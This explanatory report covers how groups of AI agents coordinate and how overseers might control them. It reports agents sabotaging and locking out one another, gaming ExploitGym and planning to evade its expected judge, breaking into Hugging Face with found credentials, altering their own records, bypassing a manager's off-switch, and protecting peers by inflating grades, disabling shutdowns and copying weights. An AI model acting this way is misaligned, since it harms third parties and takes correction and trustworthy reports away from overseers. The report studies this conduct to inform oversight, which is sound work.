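Similarity can also help agents divide work if there is a way to tell them apart. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to agree on who would get it. Five of seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts, without negotiating. For example, two copies of a model that both think the nearer agent should go need no discussion if they know which of them is nearer.

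### Sharing what each agent knows

Suppose four agents are choosing between two mills. All of them know the same two advantages of the first mill, and each also knows a different advantage of the second. Each agent therefore favours the first mill, even though together they know four advantages of the second and only two of the first. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the worse option in this situation because they discuss what everyone already knows.

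Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, such as hiring someone or buying property, with 400 trials per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better of two options about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but most of that rise is the jump to Mythos 5. Earlier evidence from HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), was less encouraging. According to *Consilience* (2026), 15 models persistently failed to combine their evidence on HiddenBench, and neither size nor reasoning strength reliably predicted success. A stronger model may therefore help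 only once it passes some threshold, but one model's result is not enough to locate it.

Agents can't simply trust every source, because some lie. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

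These two tasks seem to demand opposite habits, since an agent should listen to a lone dissenter in the hidden-profile task but learn to ignore one when a scout is lying. Anthropic argues that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, so an agent that judges each source by its record and evidence can avoid this conflict. Agents that are trying to get the right answer can still fail at either task, so the failure is mainly a lack of skill.

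### Incompatible orders

Mediratta and colleagues designed pairs of coding tasks in which a good enough solution could always satisfy both users. Anthropic removed that possibility in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language on a shared machine. The copies started with no information that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

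The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut one another out of the machine, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own work to protect it. Every model tested did this to some extent. An episode could end in three ways:

- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stand down or on some other way to settle the matter.

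Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the others were trying to do.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before making peace, so the final outcomes alone do not show that restraint rises with ability. An agent that understands its rivals can negotiate better, and one that is better at operating computers can also win by force sooner. Neither skill makes an agent stop before using force. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", yet still considered it as a way to end the fight.

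A truce may also fail the people the agents work for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In many of the better truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. This was right because only the users could decide which language they wanted.

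The instructions caused the conflict, since even the most skilled agents could not have satisfied all three users, but the agents resorted to sabotage on their own. Anderson warns that harder training could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that small mistakes in instructions lead to surprising conflicts. But agents that give way too easily could abandon their principals' goals whenever a group wants something else.

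### High-stakes games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models in 1,535 stories about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation. Each story has the structure of a simple two-player game, and each model played against a copy of itself. Across the 15 models, the pairs reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time.

Two of the games are useful for comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both take a risk, but a player who takes it alone does badly, so each may choose a safer option. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome for both is a crash. The table shows how often some of the models reached the best joint outcome:

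| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% | 63% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| **Average of 15 models** | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

The first two columns help distinguish greed from caution. A player who expects its partner to cooperate still gains by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the first game and cooperated in the second, so it seems to have trusted its partner but put its own payoff first. GPT-5.2 did worse in the stag hunt, which suggests that caution was a bigger problem for it than greed. General ability didn't explain the ranking, since Llama 3.3 70B did better than much newer models.

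The models' apparent motives depended partly on how the choice was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models reach the best joint outcome 11 percentage points less often. When Cobben and colleagues removed the prisoner's dilemma stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time, close to what Tewolde and colleagues found in their single-round games. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons might therefore defect when given the same choice as a table of numbers.

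Cobben and colleagues also tried changing the rules by adding text to the prompt. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 points, while binding agreements raised it by 3. In the game of chicken, agreements increased crashes from 6% to 38%. When told that the other player would give way, both copies often drove straight ahead.

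## Groups that agents form without being asked

Anthropic told the agents in its game-building experiment to work together, but agents can also form groups without being asked. OpenAI's agents did so at least twice in 2026, and one of those groups attacked another company. In earlier laboratory experiments, large numbers of agents settled on common habits without a leader or a plan.

### How a convention forms

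*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a "naming game" played by 24 copies of a model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five meetings, but its prompt does not mention a wider group, so it has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek general agreement.

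The groups reached general agreement anyway. With three of the four models, all agents were using the same letter within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Once one letter was slightly ahead, agents met it and matched on it more often, so its lead grew quickly. Nobody gains by defecting in a coordination problem, so the result shows that agents can develop shared rules, but not that they would keep a rule when they could gain by breaking it.

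Llama 3.1 agents developed a preference for M when they could choose only Q or M. In their first meeting, they picked each letter about half the time. After two failed meetings, agents switched to M 85% of the time if their latest partner had chosen M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if that partner had chosen Q. Testing a single new agent would not have revealed this preference, because it appeared only after the agents had interacted with others.

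Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. To succeed, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. With Llama 3.1, one convention was so weak that the group abandoned it without any such agents.

### How group size changes the outcome

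Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups that would have been too large to run directly. A single GPT-4o agent had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups increasingly settled on "African":

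| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| **3** | 60% |
| **10** | 72% |
| **100** | 98% |
| **1,000** | 100% |

Early luck can make either word win in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their history decides the result. Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test of ten agents may be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave.

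Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let them see everyone's choice at once. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others' opinions and chooses again. It gets no reward for agreeing and has no memory of earlier steps. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion fits the formula

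P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the first opinion's lead as a fraction of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 agents in a group of 50 hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time. That equals its current share, so the lead doesn't grow. With a β of 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority expands.

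Complete agreement requires a stronger pull, meaning a higher β. Even in a unanimous group, an agent chooses the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, fewer than one on average would do so if β is above (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical size beyond which the time to reach agreement grows exponentially. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

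When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, De Marzo and colleagues split them by opinion and let each group try again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

Flint and colleagues' larger groups became more predictable, while many of De Marzo and colleagues' larger groups fell apart. This is probably because an agent in the naming game always had at most five meetings to consider, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had to read a longer list as the group grew.

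De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits with the roughly 200 people who can supposedly form a stable informal group. But Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people in such groups have relationships and shared goals, while these agents only saw a list of choices. Agreement is also not always desirable. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study in which groups of AI agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

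### Messages on a dormant wiki

In September 2026, a team led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd reported that AI agents had been using DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German website, to exchange messages. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, agents made nearly 17,000 edits, 98.5% of them from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind that OpenAI often uses. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. This only roughly indicates the number of agents, because an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

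A timeline by the blogger Simon Willison shows how quickly the activity grew. Agents began posting lists of links on May 24, and a human moderator cleaned up the site on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, posted a warning to other agents and made backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

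Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, describes these agents' assignments as ordinary, harmless web searches, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traded answers on a timed test. Posting an answer took an agent little effort and could save many others a search. Although the agents had not set out to hack anything, they also discussed ways around the limits on what they could do.

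Researchers soon found smaller exchanges elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes agents leaving links for one another on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. But agents that share a place to write do not always form a group. Agents that were probably OpenAI's also left notes about their tasks on a public notepad run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The foundation's investigators found no sign that these notes led to coordination, according to Greig (2026).

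### Impossible tasks and the July message board

On July 8, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents in the group they studied were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

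OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all got software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity and leave short messages. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the store to ask the others for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

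ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness does not let anyone in. Agents with solvable tasks could finish and stop, but those with impossible ones kept looking for other ways to pass. Most of the group found the store and the messages this way.

Impossible tasks also gave the agents a common interest. Solvable tasks needed different solutions, but every agent with an impossible task needed a way to get a passing score without doing what the task required. A general method would work for all of them, and an agent could share it and still use it.

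Within hours, the group had found a shortcut that produced the correct flag for any task. OpenAI had no automated check on how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed immediately by submitting them. They did not, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated judge would check. Much of the group's later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

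### A coordinator and its rules

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget for continuing to work. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and handed over its research. The newcomer observed "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others, much as contractors became managers in the contract net. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Nobody had appointed it, and it apparently had no formal power over the others. Its advantages were its budget, the founder's notes and a plan for dividing the work. Other agents took the lead once the attack on Hugging Face had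 begun.

The agents developed rules for working with shared resources. An agent could be the "owner" of something, use a "HOLD" to ask others to leave it alone, or use a "VETO" to object to a proposal. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could make changes. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

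The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so the agent went ahead. Another agent found that somebody had changed its work despite a "HOLD".

Mailboxes spread in a way that resembled the naming game. The first agent to create a mailbox received no messages in it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created one because the main board had become overcrowded. Other agents used this one, and some made their own. Unlike the letters in the naming game, mailboxes had a practical advantage over the old habit of posting on the main board, so their spread is weaker evidence of conformity.

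After one agent accidentally posted as someone else, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures gave them something close to the persistent identities that reputation requires, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

### Risking a task for the group

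Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

Volunteering did not necessarily require much concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 1 in total, so the experiment would be justified if the agent valued another agent's pass more than 5% as much as its own.

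Many volunteers thought they had almost nothing to lose because they had already seen the flag through the shortcut and believed the judge would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." There was no such judge, so volunteers like this one could have passed and gave up far more than they realised.

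Others needed persuasion. One agent had promised to take part but tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of agents, and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and appears to have gone ahead.

This generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it but cancelled minutes before finishing its task, because it judged the risk to its own score too high. In another case, an agent's run ended right after an experiment that a fellow agent had encouraged, and the group then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

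### Joining, refusing and reporting

On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The group hoped private files there would reveal how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Early the next morning, the same agent gained access to some of the company's data. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 joined in total.

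Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it** | 97 |
| **To find solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **To obtain logins or computing resources for general use** | 66 |
| **To explore an opportunity** | 44 |
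| **Because of an assignment or a division of labour** | 25 |
| **To help peers or return their help** | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete the company's machines but kept using its stolen access.

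The clearest successful objection followed the group's own rules. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed this because it would have involved manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected had itself found the login details and first gained access to the company's data, so it evidently was willing to break into a company but not to manipulate a person in this way.

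No agent alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues' search found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few treated the board as the authority and reported problems there instead.

Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents had found little that would help them pass.

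### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read that much, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The table of reasons is especially uncertain because they did not have time to check the classifications closely.

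OpenAI supplied the data, limited the questions and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep developers willing to invite outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

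The investigators also could not run new tests on the research model that made up most of the group. Some agents had altered their own records. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale examples, but subtler changes would have been harder to notice.

### Why the agents helped one another

The shared goal explains much of the cooperation. Almost all the agents that joined during the busiest hour wanted to learn about the scoring program, and an agent usually lost little by sharing a discovery. A selfish agent with an impossible task could have taken part for the same reason. But it would not have started an experiment whose results would arrive only after its own run had ended. It could also have read the board without contributing, but Wijk and colleagues saw little of this free-riding.

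Training may explain some of this willingness. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for another agent, played an important role in making them defer to other agents. An agent with that habit might treat a message from an agent it doesn't know as a legitimate assignment, which would help explain how a coordinator with no formal power could direct so many others. Only a quarter of the agents in the table cited an assignment or a division of labour, but a trained habit need not appear in an agent's reasoning.

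Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson reports that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to work with agents in other test runs. Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, so the case does not show whether that training is necessary for such coordination. Running models with and without subagent training on the same impossible tasks would be a much better test.

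*Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers some evidence of deference from a much smaller group. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, a chat service and lasting memory, and some tried to mislead them. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The researchers had given the agents the means to communicate, so the study shows how agents behave once connected, not whether they would seek one another out.

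Agents may also defer to their peers without being given orders. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, many models followed a majority even when they had nothing to gain. The July agents had better reasons to follow, because a large group at work was evidence that its methods might succeed. Participation rose sharply after the first successful break-in, which suggests that agents were responding to the opportunity as well as to the size of the group.

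The high rate of participation also reflects which agents used the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used it, and those that did had usually been looking for ways to cheat already. Anderson notes that such agents may have been unusually open to their peers' influence because it helped justify what they were doing. Anderson also cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to limit. Agents with ordinary tasks might therefore resist a group more often than these did.

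The agents may also have imitated human solidarity. They wrote about fairness, sacrifice and the "collective", shared what they had, and accepted leaders they did not know, like strangers organising after a disaster. Human writing contains many such stories, so a model could reproduce the behaviour, or only the words, without valuing its peers. Researchers could test this by telling agents that an experiment would help nobody and seeing whether they still volunteered, a check similar to Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game.

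No single explanation covers all the evidence. The shared goal best explains the exchange of information and the attack. It does not fully explain the sacrifices, but the agents underestimated how much they were giving up, so even a weak concern for peers or a modest habit of obedience could have been enough to produce them.

### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson concludes from these incidents that testing agents one at a time cannot establish whether a group of them will be safe. The July agents became more capable together because each could build on the others' discoveries. Copies of one model are also likely to go wrong in the same circumstances, so an unusual situation can affect hundreds of agents at once. This can be dangerous even if the agents have no secret long-term plan, as in July, when a strong desire to pass a test was enough.

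Anderson also argues that groups like this will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, recruit others and keep going after a setback. The July incident supports only part of this argument. The agents sought one another out when they were stuck, and their methods became much more drastic, but their aim was still a passing score.

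OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6 when it replaced the internal software store, but new agents were leaving messages for one another again within about two days. The agent that started the main July board did not know about the previous boards. It may have thought of the idea independently because it faced the same obstacle. But OpenAI's agents had also been using such boards during training since May, so the model may have learned the habit there.

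Messages on the July board began with "zz", which Mowshowitz traces to the wiki, where agents had begun the names of their backup pages with "ZZZ". This is weak evidence that something carried over, since agents could have invented such a simple label twice. If the habit did pass through training, deleting a message board would not remove it from the next set of agents.

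## Overseeing groups of agents

A group of agents can fail even when each member would pass an inspection on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the Australian government, gives the example of a travel booking. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of ticket. The booking agent makes assumptions about both that are usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a compulsory field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake.

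The same problem can affect a group's response to correction. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A company could check that each of its agents is corrigible and still have a group that bypasses its manager.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends a 2017 single-agent model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that model, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time.

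The agent has to estimate u. If its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both at 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, the agent is confident enough to act rather than risk a mistaken refusal. If μ is lower, it switches itself off. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reports that an agent facing an adversary typically asks a person more often as it becomes less sure which game it is in.

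Agrawal and colleagues then imagine a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent, and a manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. When the other campaign is off, each agent waits, because 0.48 is within the range. When both campaigns are possible, the agents expect these payoffs, with the first agent's listed first:

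| | Second agent waits | Second agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent waits** | 0.39, 0.40 | −0.18, 0.39 |
| **First agent acts** | 0.41, 0.03 | −0.10, 0.10 |

The first agent does better by bypassing the manager whatever the second does, and the second then does better by doing the same. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. If only one agent waits, the manager can run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Both agents already want only the firm's profit but disagree about the facts, so greater concern for each other would not help.

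In general, an agent's choice depends on how much its action adds to what the other agent is doing. If the values of the two actions add up, the other agent's action doesn't affect the choice, and any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group. If, instead, running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55. That is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" for this reason. But a small bonus affects only agents already near the limit. An agent that expected 0.1, for example, would still wait unless the bonus exceeded 0.4.

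The result depends on several other assumptions. The agents choose at the same time, cannot talk, and know each other's beliefs. The manager sometimes makes mistakes. If the manager never did, waiting would always be at least as good as acting. Each agent can also launch its campaign without the manager. A firm could remove that option by giving only the manager the password to the advertising account, which is easier than changing what the agents believe. The theorem proves that such groups are possible, but it does not show how common they are among language models.

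An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example with two principals. Two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. This is a stag hunt, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A credible promise to wait would be enough to keep both systems waiting, unlike in the advertising example, where the first agent acts even if it knows that the second will wait.

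### What deters a defector

An overseer can also punish agents that misbehave. To deter them, as with price-fixing, the fine times the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the offence. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that gain is 1, so an overseer who catches 20% of defections needs a fine above 5. Wrongly fining cooperators raises this figure, because an agent that might be fined anyway has less reason to cooperate. If the overseer also fines 10% of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 10 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 10.

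An agent that cares about its victim is easier to deter. If defection gains the agent 1 and its partner loses 2, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w values defection at 1 − 2w. When w is 0.4, defection is worth 0.2 to the agent, so a 20% chance of detection deters it if the fine is above 1.

But a fine has to matter to the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists substitutes for money, including lower rewards in training, loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from a marketplace. It also describes a simulation in which simple pricing programs learned to collude. The experimenters subtracted a penalty from a program's reward when it charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

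Those programs learned from each penalty they received. A language model that has finished training may not learn from a penalty unless it can read about it, and an agent that exists for only one task has no future earnings to lose. Its principal does have future earnings to lose, which is one reason to attach penalties to a persistent identity.

### The price of a report

Overseers see only part of what agents do, so they may depend on other agents to report misconduct. Suppose a witness would receive a reward r for reporting a peer, and the peer would then lose F. If the witness gives the peer's losses a weight of w, it reports only if

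r > wF

A witness with no concern for the peer will report for any reward. If the witness's concern for the peer, w, is 0.4 and the peer's penalty, F, is 5, the reward must exceed 2. Mutual concern makes defection less attractive, but it also raises the reward needed to get a report.

This can make a heavier fine counterproductive. Suppose a selfish agent would gain 1 by cheating an outsider, and there is a 50% chance that a peer who puts a weight of 0.4 on the agent's losses will see it. The reward for reporting is 1. With a fine of 2.4, the witness reports because 0.4 × 2.4 is just under 1, and the expected fine of 1.2 deters the agent from cheating. If the overseer raises the fine to 4, the witness would need a reward above 1.6 to report, so it stays silent and the agent expects no fine.

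The formula leaves out the victims. If a report would also spare outsiders a loss of H, and the witness weights that loss by v, it reports when r + vH exceeds wF. Concern for everyone can therefore encourage reports, while concern only for the witness's own group, which people usually call loyalty, discourages them.

The peer might also pay the witness to keep quiet. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 for organisations in which an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The peer will pay up to F to avoid the penalty, and a witness that doesn't care about the peer will accept anything above r, so the peer can buy the witness's silence whenever F exceeds r.

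Concern doesn't change that condition, but it lowers the price of silence. A witness with a weight of w regrets part of the bribe because its peer has to pay it, but it would regret the peer's punishment too. The smallest bribe it will accept is (r − wF) / (1 − w). With a reward of 3 and a penalty of 5, this gives:

| Witness's concern for the peer | Reward needed for a report if there are no bribes | Smallest bribe that buys silence |
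|---|---|---|
| **0** | Any | 3 |
| **0.2** | More than 1 | 2.5 |
| **0.4** | More than 2 | 1.67 |
| **0.6** | More than 3 | None needed |

The prospect of paying a stranger at least 3 for silence may deter the peer almost as well as a fine would, although the overseer never learns what happened. Two agents that plan an offence together can avoid this cost because the bribe stays between them.

### Remedies for loyalty and for bribery

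Some remedies work against bribery but do little against loyalty. If three witnesses can each collect a reward of 3 for reporting, a selfish peer would have to pay 9 to silence them all, which is more than the 5 it stands to lose. But three witnesses that are loyal enough will all keep quiet without a bribe. Anonymous reporting also discourages bribery, because the peer cannot tell whether a witness kept its promise to stay quiet, but a loyal witness would not have reported anyway.

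To guard against loyalty, monitors should have no attachment to the agents they watch. Idowu and colleagues note that human regulators rotate their staff because inspectors who spend years with an industry can come to share its outlook. Replacing an AI monitor would remove its history with a particular peer, but another copy of the same model would have any general reluctance to cause harm that the first one had. Rotation also does little to prevent bribery, because a monitor can accept a bribe from an agent it has no history with.

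Raising the reward for reporting to equal the penalty works against both loyalty and bribery, as long as the witness cares less about the peer than about itself. But a reward larger than the penalty would let two agents stage an offence, report it and share the profit. Lowering the penalty also reduces both problems, but it weakens deterrence. This may be worthwhile when the penalty is a shutdown and the overseer would be satisfied with a repair.

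Leniency is useful when the witness is guilty too. European competition authorities fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first agent to report a colluding group, and argue that this would put its members in a prisoner's dilemma in which each has an incentive to confess first.

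That is true only if silence is risky. Suppose two guilty agents each face a fine of F and there is a chance s that the overseer will catch them without a confession. Staying silent costs each an expected sF, and an agent with concern for its partner also counts w times its partner's expected loss. Confessing costs it only wF. It therefore confesses, assuming the partner stays silent, if

s > w / (1 + w)

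When w is 0, any risk of detection is enough, but when w is 0.4, the risk must exceed about 29%. Leniency therefore adds to other forms of detection but cannot fully replace them when agents are loyal.

### Do models protect their peers?

Many proposals for oversight already include monitoring by AI agents, so it matters how these agents treat the ones they monitor. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Dawn Song's team at the University of California. Seven models from six developers worked for an invented company and had to assess another AI agent or manage the files containing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The instructions did not ask the models to protect anything, but company documents or stored memories described how well the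 two agents had worked together.

In one task, a model had to grade a year of financial results. The results showed steady losses, so the rules required a C, which would trigger the peer's shutdown. In another, the model had to delete files from a server that held the peer's weights. All seven models sometimes protected the peer by inflating grades, disabling its shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere or behaving honestly only when they believed people were watching. Song's team calls this peer-preservation and says in its newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), that the term describes only behaviour and does not imply that the models have real intentions.

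In some conditions, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good record in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Models also protected peers with bad records, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much easier for an overseer to deal with than a false grade, even if both delay the shutdown.

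*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the model behind the service may have changed. There is therefore stronger evidence that the behaviour exists than for any particular rate.

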